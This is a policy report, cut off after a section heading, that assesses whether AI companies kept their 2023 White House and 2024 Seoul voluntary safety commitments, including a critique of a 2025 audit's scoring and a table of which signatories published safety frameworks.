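# Did AI companies keep their 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul safety commitments?

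## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises about safety, security and public trust at the White House. Nine more companies joined them over the following year. In May 2024 sixteen companies, several of which had also made the White House promises, agreed to a second set at an AI summit in Seoul, and four more had added their names by February 2025. Neither set is legally binding. The White House commitments range from testing models for hacking ability to watermarking AI-generated images. The Seoul commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are mostly about severe risks. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it would assess such risks in its most advanced models and what it would do if they grew too large.

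Whether a company kept its word often turns on details of wording, because the promises are narrower in places than the announcements suggested.

### Who agreed to what

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the 21 July 2023 fact sheet, lists the first seven companies. The White House announced eight more that September. Apple joined last, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

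On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the sixteen companies making the Seoul commitments. On 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, British officials added four companies to the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified the four.

| Commitments | Date | Companies |
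|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| White House | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
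| Seoul | 7 February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA |

This report counts a company as a signatory if it publicly agreed to a text, even if no one signed it. Ten companies agreed to both sets of commitments. Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability agreed only to the White House commitments, so they never promised a safety framework. Another ten companies, including xAI and Mistral, agreed only to the Seoul commitments and never to the detailed White House text.

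### The eight White House commitments

The full July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Under it the companies took on the following.

1. Red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts, by staff or outsiders, to make a model behave dangerously or reveal dangerous abilities. The companies promised it for every major public release within scope and promised to draw on independent experts. The testers were to look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to publish their procedures.
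2. Information sharing, although here they agreed only to "work toward" it. The firm duty is to establish or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of news about dangerous capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards. No company promised to report any particular kind of incident to anyone.
3. Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. The companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. All of this applies to unreleased weights only.
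4. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws. A company can offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or add its AI systems to a bug bounty it already runs.
5. Labels for AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks, provenance data or both, plus a tool that lets people check whether a given item came from the company's system. Written text is outside the promise. So are systems that a company launched before it had developed its watermark, and there is no date by which it must develop one.
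6. A public report for every significant new model release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, the important limitations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually call such a document a system card or model card. They may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish.
7. Research on societal risks, including discrimination, privacy and harm to children. The companies "commit generally" to this, and it is hard to think of a large AI developer that could fail.
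8. Work on AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, along with support for education and training.

### Which models count

A scope clause near the top of the July text substantially narrows these promises. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Within days, the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the model-specific promises would not cover systems no more capable than GPT-4, and seemed not to cover narrow-purpose systems either. The public fact sheet omits this limit and describes testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release".

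The text also leaves unclear whether "current" in this clause means as of July 2023 or as of each model's release. The first reading covers nearly every later flagship, while the second covers only a model that takes the overall lead.

The test changed for the companies that joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. A new flagship from Cohere or IBM would therefore count even if OpenAI already sold something stronger, so this test covers more models from companies behind the leaders. Neither test covers smaller, cheaper versions of an existing flagship.

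The September text is also softer in places. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and testers had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". So the sixteen White House signatories did not all make quite the same promise. Read literally, the July text allowed Meta or Amazon to release a model less capable than the industry's best without publishing a report on it.

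### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

The Seoul text covers "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many different tasks and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Unlike the July 2023 text, it includes models that only match the most advanced ones, but a company whose models are some way behind can still argue that it has no frontier model. The full text is available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

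In the opening of the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which was held in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what the companies have to do and, in effect, what a framework has to contain.

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the model's abilities, its likely uses and misuses, how well their safeguards work, and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

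Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments is more demanding than any White House item. Each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, take input from trusted actors such as its home government, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a promise merely to "take catastrophic risks seriously" does not meet the commitment.

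Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, if those safeguards fall short, a company continues developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. That last promise, which the UK government put near the top of its press release, is the strongest in either text, but the company sets the threshold, makes the assessment and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

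Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the preceding paragraphs and to contribute to emerging standards. Paragraph VI commits them to assign internal roles and resources and set up governance to make sure they follow paragraphs I to V.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could keep this promise by saying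 that none of them take part.

Two further passages in the opening affect any judgement of whether the companies kept their commitments. The first lists "current best practices" that the companies affirmed they would implement, repeating all eight White House items in short form. This committed Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu to red-teaming, weight security, content labels and public reporting, though without the detail of the 2023 text. The second allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", given the state of the science, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A company that rewrites its framework silently is therefore not acting within the text. The passage covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so on a generous reading even the promise in paragraph IV can change.

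### What outsiders can check

The framework is the easiest promise to check, because a company either had or had not published one when the Paris summit opened. Reports on models are the next easiest. Anyone can compare a model's launch date with the date of its system card and read the card, although which models were in scope is open to dispute. Bug bounties have public rules, and researchers can check for watermarks in images they generate with a company's product.

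Red-teaming is harder to verify. The public sees the company's own account of it, sometimes with a report from an outside tester, and can more easily confirm that the testing took place than that it was done well.

Outsiders can see very little of how companies secure model weights or what information they share privately. A theft of weights would be evidence of failure, but the absence of any known theft is weak evidence of success. A company can say nothing about its security without breaching the White House text, because companies promised good security in commitment 3 but didn't promise to describe it. The Seoul text is a little stricter. Paragraph III includes security controls for weights, and signatories promise in paragraph VII to be transparent about paragraph III, so they owe the public some account of their security, subject to the exception for sensitive information. That promise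 doesn't cover information sharing, which is in a list of best practices outside the numbered paragraphs. The intended recipients are best placed to confirm whether companies shared the information.

Neither text gave an agency the job of collecting evidence, required companies to report regularly to a government, or set a penalty for breaking a promise. The White House presented its commitments as a "bridge to government action" and promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. At Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but told reporters that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Academics, non-profits and journalists have done most of the checking, working mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

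### Four possible verdicts

Each promise gets one of four verdicts, because the evidence is so uneven that a plain "kept" or "broken" would often mislead. The verdicts do not rate a company as a whole.

Substantive compliance means that evidence shows the company did what it promised, including the elements the text requires. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. This meets commitment 2's requirement to establish or join a forum.

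Nominal compliance means that a document or step exists under the right name but lacks required elements. A safety framework without thresholds would be nominal. So would a form for reporting flaws if a company offered no rewards, because commitment 4 calls for bounties, contests or prizes. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities, which is useful but could not satisfy commitment 4 on its own.

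A company counts as non-compliant only if it failed to keep a promise that was due and that the public could check. The clearest case is a Seoul signatory that had not published a safety framework when the Paris summit opened.

The remaining verdict, "undetermined", applies to promises that did not require public proof and for which no public evidence exists either way. This is usually the verdict on whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it.

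### Where the pledges stand now

None of these promises has an end date. In both versions of the White House text, the companies say they intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A change of president does not meet that condition. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms, but neither version of the text makes the promises depend on that order, and fifteen of the sixteen companies had made them before it existed (Apple joined later). State and EU laws on safety frameworks now cover some of the same issues, but they probably don't meet the condition either, because the eight commitments also include bug bounties and research on bias.

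In early 2025, Anthropic removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website without notice. The watchdog group The Midas Project spotted the change, and OODA Loop reported it in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

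The Seoul commitments faded from view at the Delhi summit of February 2026, where the Indian government announced new voluntary company pledges to publish anonymised data about how people use AI and to improve AI in under-represented languages. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that these pledges did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on risk. Nobody at Delhi withdrew the Seoul commitments or asked the companies how well they had kept them.

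The US government introduced two more voluntary measures later that year. In June, Trump signed an order allowing developers to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared it to a mandatory requirement that he had revoked. On 29 September, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, all of them Seoul signatories, signed a one-page White House accord. According to the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes the accord at length, each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

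The outside audit and the board committee go beyond the 2023 promises. But the auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, so outsiders may find this accord harder to check than the Seoul text. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

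On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The developers that signed promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut models down, even during training. Five of the companies listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

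## Scoring the White House signatories on their public documents

The broadest check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It scored all sixteen signatories on what each had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half.

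These scores measure how much public evidence a company has given that it is keeping its commitments. For most of the eight commitments, a low score is weak evidence that the company broke its promise, because it never promised to disclose what it did.

### From a promise to a score

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which produced 480 scores. Seven indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for finding flaws, so reporting counts three and a half times as much toward a company's total, although the White House never ranked the commitments.

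A company got a yes only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores. A no can mean that the documents fell short or that the researchers found no relevant ones.

They first collected each company's main documents: system cards, technical reports, safety frameworks, blog posts and bug bounty rules. They then ran a scripted query for each pairing of company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.3.

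For example, commitment 3, on security for model weights, includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To pass this indicator, a company had to restrict access to authorised staff who needed it for their role, and the restriction had to apply to the weights themselves. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection failed because it had described limits on access to data and code, not weights. Anthropic also failed because the scorers found nothing that tied the access management tools discussed in its safety framework to the weights. Any of the companies that failed might have had excellent controls but not described them.

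### The totals

The table gives each company's total, counted from the 480 scores in the paper's appendix. The last column leaves out points that the scorers awarded automatically because a promise did not apply to the company.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Share | Share printed in the paper's text | Share without automatic points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
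| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| NVIDIA | 15 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | missing | 42.3% |
| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 30.4% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | 43.4% | 34.6% |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
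| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Scale AI | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Stability | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The main text and the appendix give different scores for several companies. The main text gives Microsoft and OpenAI 83.3% each, but the appendix gives Microsoft three points fewer. The main text also scores Anthropic and Google one point too high and omits Salesforce from its list.

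The appendix is probably the more reliable source for the leading companies' scores. The paper reports an average of 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which matches the average from their appendix totals. The percentages printed beside their names average 77.2%.

The overall average also varies. The full paper gives 52.3%, which is correct if Palantir has 11 points and Salesforce 14. The appendix gives them 14 and 15, which makes the average 53.1%. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' shorter version in the conference proceedings gives 54%. These inconsistencies are small, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two points between companies.

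### Why Forum members did better

The six Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places. The other ten signatories averaged 39.0% according to the paper, or 40.3% according to its appendix. Either way, the gap between the two groups' averages is about 35 percentage points.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because belonging to the Forum was enough to earn two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the members would average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, which would narrow the gap by only about four percentage points.

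Wang and colleagues also found that companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 42.5% for the September group. This nearly repeats the previous finding, because the July group is the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, so joining early does not seem to have helped much on its own. The researchers suspect that the promises suited the July group's businesses better. That seems right, because much of the White House text is about testing and guarding powerful models, and Palantir and Scale AI mostly do other things.

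Apple joined in July 2024, so it had about five months before the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen.

### Results for the eight commitments

| Commitment | Indicators | Points earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| 3. Security for model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
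| 5. Labels for AI-generated content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92.2% |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64.3% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 54.7% |
| 8. Help with society's challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

Seven companies showed that their own staff had red-teamed models for misuse, societal harms and national security risks, and eight showed red-teaming by outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got a yes for covering every danger on the White House list. Google fell short on tool use, Microsoft on self-replication, and Amazon and Meta on both.

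Some companies earned the point for outside testing on weak evidence. Cohere, NVIDIA, Scale AI and Stability each earned it by taking part in a single event in 2023, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The commitment was to use outside experts for every major release within scope, and taking part in one event doesn't show that they did. IBM had hired another company to test its Granite models but earned no credit because it gave no details of how the testing worked.

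**Information sharing.** All sixteen companies passed the easiest indicator by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group convened by the federal standards agency NIST. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed the indicator on sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for AI models, access to new models before and after release.

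Eight companies earned the point for sharing information with other companies. The six Forum members earned it through that membership, and IBM and Salesforce earned it by belonging to another industry group, the AI Alliance. Membership shows that a company has somewhere to share information, but a member that never shared any would have earned the same point.

The paper's best-known finding is that companies scored an average of 17% on the commitment to secure model weights, with eleven scoring zero. The figure in the appendix is 22.9%, and the difference is entirely due to Palantir. The main text counts Palantir among the eleven companies on zero, but in the appendix the scorers gave it all three points automatically because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models.

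These two treatments are inconsistent. If eleven companies have no points and none has full marks, as the text states, the other five can have at most ten of the 48 possible points, or 20.8%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, so the correct figure is eight out of 48, or 16.7%. Excluding Palantir raises it to 17.8%.

Anthropic was the only developer to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats. Meta had written that it intended to set one up, but the scorers did not accept a stated intention as evidence. The commitment protects only unreleased model weights, so even full compliance would not cover the Llama weights that Meta publishes.

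The White House text lets companies reward people for finding flaws through either a new bounty or an extended bug bounty, but the researchers scored these as separate indicators. Google extended its existing programme to generative AI and got one point out of two. Adobe, Amazon and Meta lost a point for the same reason. Inflection lost one because it set up a new bounty and had no older one to extend.

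If either route is enough, eight of the sixteen companies (50%) kept this promise on the published evidence, well above the paper's 34.4%. The other eight scored zero. Salesforce had claimed credit for its bug bounty, but its description did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

**Public reports.** Every company reported what its model could do. Fifteen listed uses that they prohibit or advise against. But only seven reported on societal risks such as bias, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

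Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they had tested their models adversarially but left out the results. If the commitment covered those models, this is nominal compliance. The finding is among the most solid in the audit because the companies had specifically promised to publish the results.

The indicator on safety evaluations is less reliable. Only five companies passed, because the scorers wanted results on severe risks, such as those involving chemical and biological weapons or child safety. Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA published safety results but failed because none covered weapons. A company that tested for weapons risks but withheld dangerous findings, as the White House text allows, would fail this indicator despite keeping its promise.

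**Research on societal risks.** The four indicators for commitment 7 are empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues rightly complain that nobody can tell how much would be enough. They set a minimum standard and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

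Twelve companies passed on safety research, eleven on protecting children and ten on privacy. Only Google and Inflection passed on trust and safety teams, because the scorers required a named team with evidence that it had resources or authority. OpenAI's safety and security committee did not count. Most of the other fourteen companies probably had an empowered team of this kind but had not written about it in the way the indicator required.

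**Help with society's challenges.** Commitment 8 is just as vague, but the researchers scored it much more strictly. To count, a project had to serve the public rather than make money, and the company had to do more than fund it. Nine companies met this standard for research, and eight met it for training students and workers.

No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which required a lasting programme and coverage of AI's capabilities, nature, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI failed because the fund's description covered only the capabilities of these topics. Another team of scorers could easily have passed half the companies on the same evidence.

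Public benefit was also hard to separate from business. Amazon failed on research because its services to drug developers are commercial, but Palantir passed for a partnership in which an energy company would use its software to drive the move to green energy, which sounds commercial too. The totals for commitments 7 and 8 reflect the researchers' scoring criteria more than which companies kept their promises.

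### Points for having nothing to label

The White House signatories earned 59 points for content labels, 92.2% of those available, and fourteen companies got full marks. However, 33 of the 59 points do not reflect any labeling. Eight companies (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) had no flagship model that produced images or audio, so the scorers automatically gave each of them all four points. They also gave Amazon one point automatically because its Nova models did not produce audio.

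It is reasonable not to penalise a company for failing to label pictures it does not make, but awarding it full marks raises its total for something it never did. Leaving the four indicators out would have been better.

Excluding the four points given for having nothing to label, and the four available, lowers Anthropic's score from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (76.9%). Low scorers lose more. Scale AI drops from 11 out of 30 (36.7%) to 7 out of 26 (26.9%). Adobe has the same published total as Scale AI, but it earned its four labelling points by building tools that attach a record of origin to images, audio and video.

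Also removing Palantir's three automatic points on security lowers the overall average to 49.3% when all remaining scores are pooled. It widens the gap between Forum members and the other companies to about 40 percentage points, because most of the automatic points went to companies outside the Forum.

The companies that made images or audio scored well. Wang and colleagues give them an average of 83.9%, which matches 26 of the 31 points that applied to them. The paper counts seven such companies, but its appendix lists eight. Many of these companies use an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity to attach a record of origin to a file. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the scorers found no evidence that it had, and it got none of the four points.

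A point here means that a company announced a labelling system. Field tests are needed to check whether a given image carries the label and whether the label survives editing.

### How far the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls "substantial agreement". All four researchers then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

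The figure flatters the method somewhat, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The paper does not report an agreement rate corrected for chance or say how often each scorer answered yes. But suppose that each did so as often as the final scores do, 53.1% of the time. Chance alone would then produce agreement on:

0.531² + 0.469² ≈ 0.502

By chance alone, the two scorers would have agreed on about 241 of the 480 items. They initially agreed on about 363, which is 122 of the possible 239 agreements beyond chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable for such vague promises, but it doesn't make the scores precise. On average, the scorers initially disagreed about seven of each company's 30 indicators.

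The published reasons also suggest that the scorers did not always apply their criteria evenly. Google got the point for limiting access to weights because it stated, in general terms, that only necessary personnel have access. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure but did not get the point, on the grounds that infrastructure is not the same as weights. On societal risks, Meta failed because its system card covered cyberattacks, child safety and weapons but not fairness and bias. OpenAI passed on the stated grounds that its card assessed weapons risks and effects on occupations.

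The reasons are only a sentence or two long, and the scorers may well have seen better evidence than they wrote down. Still, in both cases they gave the more generous reading to one of the top-scoring companies.

The scores still support a rough grouping. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had documented the most, Amazon and Meta somewhat less, and most of the others less than half of what the indicators cover. Apple had documented very little. A different pair of scorers could easily change the order within those groups. The findings largely agree with a 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done.

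### Is silence a breach?

The main objection to the audit is that a company can keep a promise without saying so publicly. Wang and colleagues accept this, noting that only commitment 6, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, and that companies may have good reasons not to disclose security details or information they share with governments.

That is slightly too generous to the companies, since they also promised under commitment 1 to publish their red-teaming procedures. But the objection is still serious. Of the 225 "no" scores in the appendix, 40 concern public reports and 31 concern red-teaming. The other 154, more than two-thirds, concern promises that a company could have kept without publishing anything.

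The researchers reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises with much publicity and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. As evidence, they note that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had disclosed enough to pass, although no company passed all three. If OpenAI can describe how it controls access to its weights, Google or Meta can presumably do so too.

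These are good arguments for companies to publish more, but they do not establish that a silent company broke its promise. In most of the paper, a score of no means only that the search did not find sufficient documentation. The abstract, however, refers to "systemically poor performance" on weight security, when the evidence shows poor disclosure of it.

A company's silence should count against it more if it had reason to speak. A bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it, so finding no trace of one is fairly good evidence that none exists (Cohere had an invitation-only programme, but published too little about it for the scorers to judge). Companies also tend to publicise their training schemes and climate projects, so silence about those is evidence too. But companies have some reason not to describe their protections against insiders even when these are strong, and more reason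 when they are weak. Silence about the security of model weights therefore doesn't show whether a company kept its commitment, and neither does silence about what companies privately tell each other or their governments.

A yes can be unreliable because it rests on the company's word. The researchers did not test whether OpenAI's access controls or Anthropic's insider-threat programme worked. They also noticed companies giving themselves too much credit. Meta, for example, claimed to fulfil the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that material as public reporting and required something more for information sharing.

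Even for public reports, a score of "no" doesn't always mean the company owed a report. The researchers chose flagship models to fit the September 2023 scope clause, but the seven July signatories had agreed to cover only models that beat the industry frontier. Microsoft's score rests partly on Phi-4 and Meta's partly on Llama 3.3, neither of which led the industry. On a strict reading, the two companies owed no reports on these models, so the gaps in their reports didn't break their commitments.

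The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company could have earned many of its points by carrying on as before. The search covered everything since the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is older. Both of Meta's points under commitment 8 come from documents dated 2022, and Salesforce's point on protecting children cites one from 2019.

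The scores describe the companies' conduct as of the end of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that the researchers judged, and a company's present conduct could be better or worse than its score. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its commitments beside the steps it had taken, and recommended that other companies do the same. Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website within months of the cut-off.

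### Three proposals for better promises

The researchers put much of the blame on the White House text, and they make three proposals for future commitments.

They want each commitment to name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protect children" names neither, and the text on red-teaming never specifies how much testing is enough. The public document could stay short and readable, with the detail in an appendix.

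They also want commitments to be targeted. All sixteen companies made much the same promises, although some build frontier models and others mainly sell software that uses them, so Palantir promised to secure model weights that it may not have. The alternative is to write commitments for each company or each role in the supply chain. The White House did something like this in its 2024 voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

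The last proposal is to make commitments publicly verifiable. Each company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each promise and what it would not have done otherwise. Such reports would have settled many of the 154 doubtful scores. They would also address whether the promises changed anything, which outsiders cannot determine well by searching documents.

A report of this kind would still be the company's own account, and someone would have to check its security claims in confidence. But a fixed date and a named document would at least make failure visible. The Seoul commitments already had both, because companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

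## Which Seoul signatories published a safety framework, and when

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. Around that date, ten of the sixteen had published a safety framework, although the one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a draft with blank thresholds. Magic, which joined the commitments three days before the summit, had also published one, and NVIDIA did so later in 2025. The other eight signatories had published no framework for severe risks when outsiders last checked.

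### The record, company by company

The most complete record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the frameworks. METR is a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it first proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. The early-2025 version lists eleven companies with a framework and seven without one. IBM and Samsung are in neither group, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on a user's device. In a later version, METR added NVIDIA and replaced xAI's draft with a finished document.

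METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), revised in December 2025, names the same twelve companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the frameworks for SaferAI, also counted twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies, seven of them Seoul signatories, on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Around the Paris summit, February 2025 | Latest known position |
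|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Framework, first published September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| Cohere | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
| G42 | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
| Google | Framework | Framework, June 2026 |
| Meta | Framework | Framework, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
| Naver | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
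| OpenAI | Framework, marked "beta" | Framework, June 2026 |
| xAI | Draft with blank thresholds | Full version August 2025, latest version June 2026 |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | No framework, December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI only | Nothing further, December 2025 |
| Inflection | Nothing | Nothing, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Nothing | Nothing, June 2026 |
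| Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Nothing, December 2025 |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | Nothing | Nothing, June 2026 |
| Magic (joined 7 February 2025) | Framework | Framework, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA (joined 7 February 2025) | Nothing | Framework by December 2025 |
| 01.AI (joined 7 February 2025) | Nothing | Nothing, December 2025 |
| MiniMax (joined 7 February 2025) | Nothing | Nothing, December 2025 |

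The middle column may not show exactly which companies met the deadline. METR's early list includes the four companies that joined on 7 February, so it dates from that day or later, and a framework published a week or two late would look the same on it as one published on time. This hardly matters for most companies, but it does for xAI, whose draft has a date after the summit in its file name.

At least one of these frameworks predates the Seoul summit. METR dates the first version of Anthropic's to September 2023, eight months earlier. The British government allowed for such cases when it announced the commitments, saying that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anthropic had therefore already met the commitment to publish when it signed, but its framework is not evidence that the commitment changed anything.

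### Ten out of sixteen, in two senses

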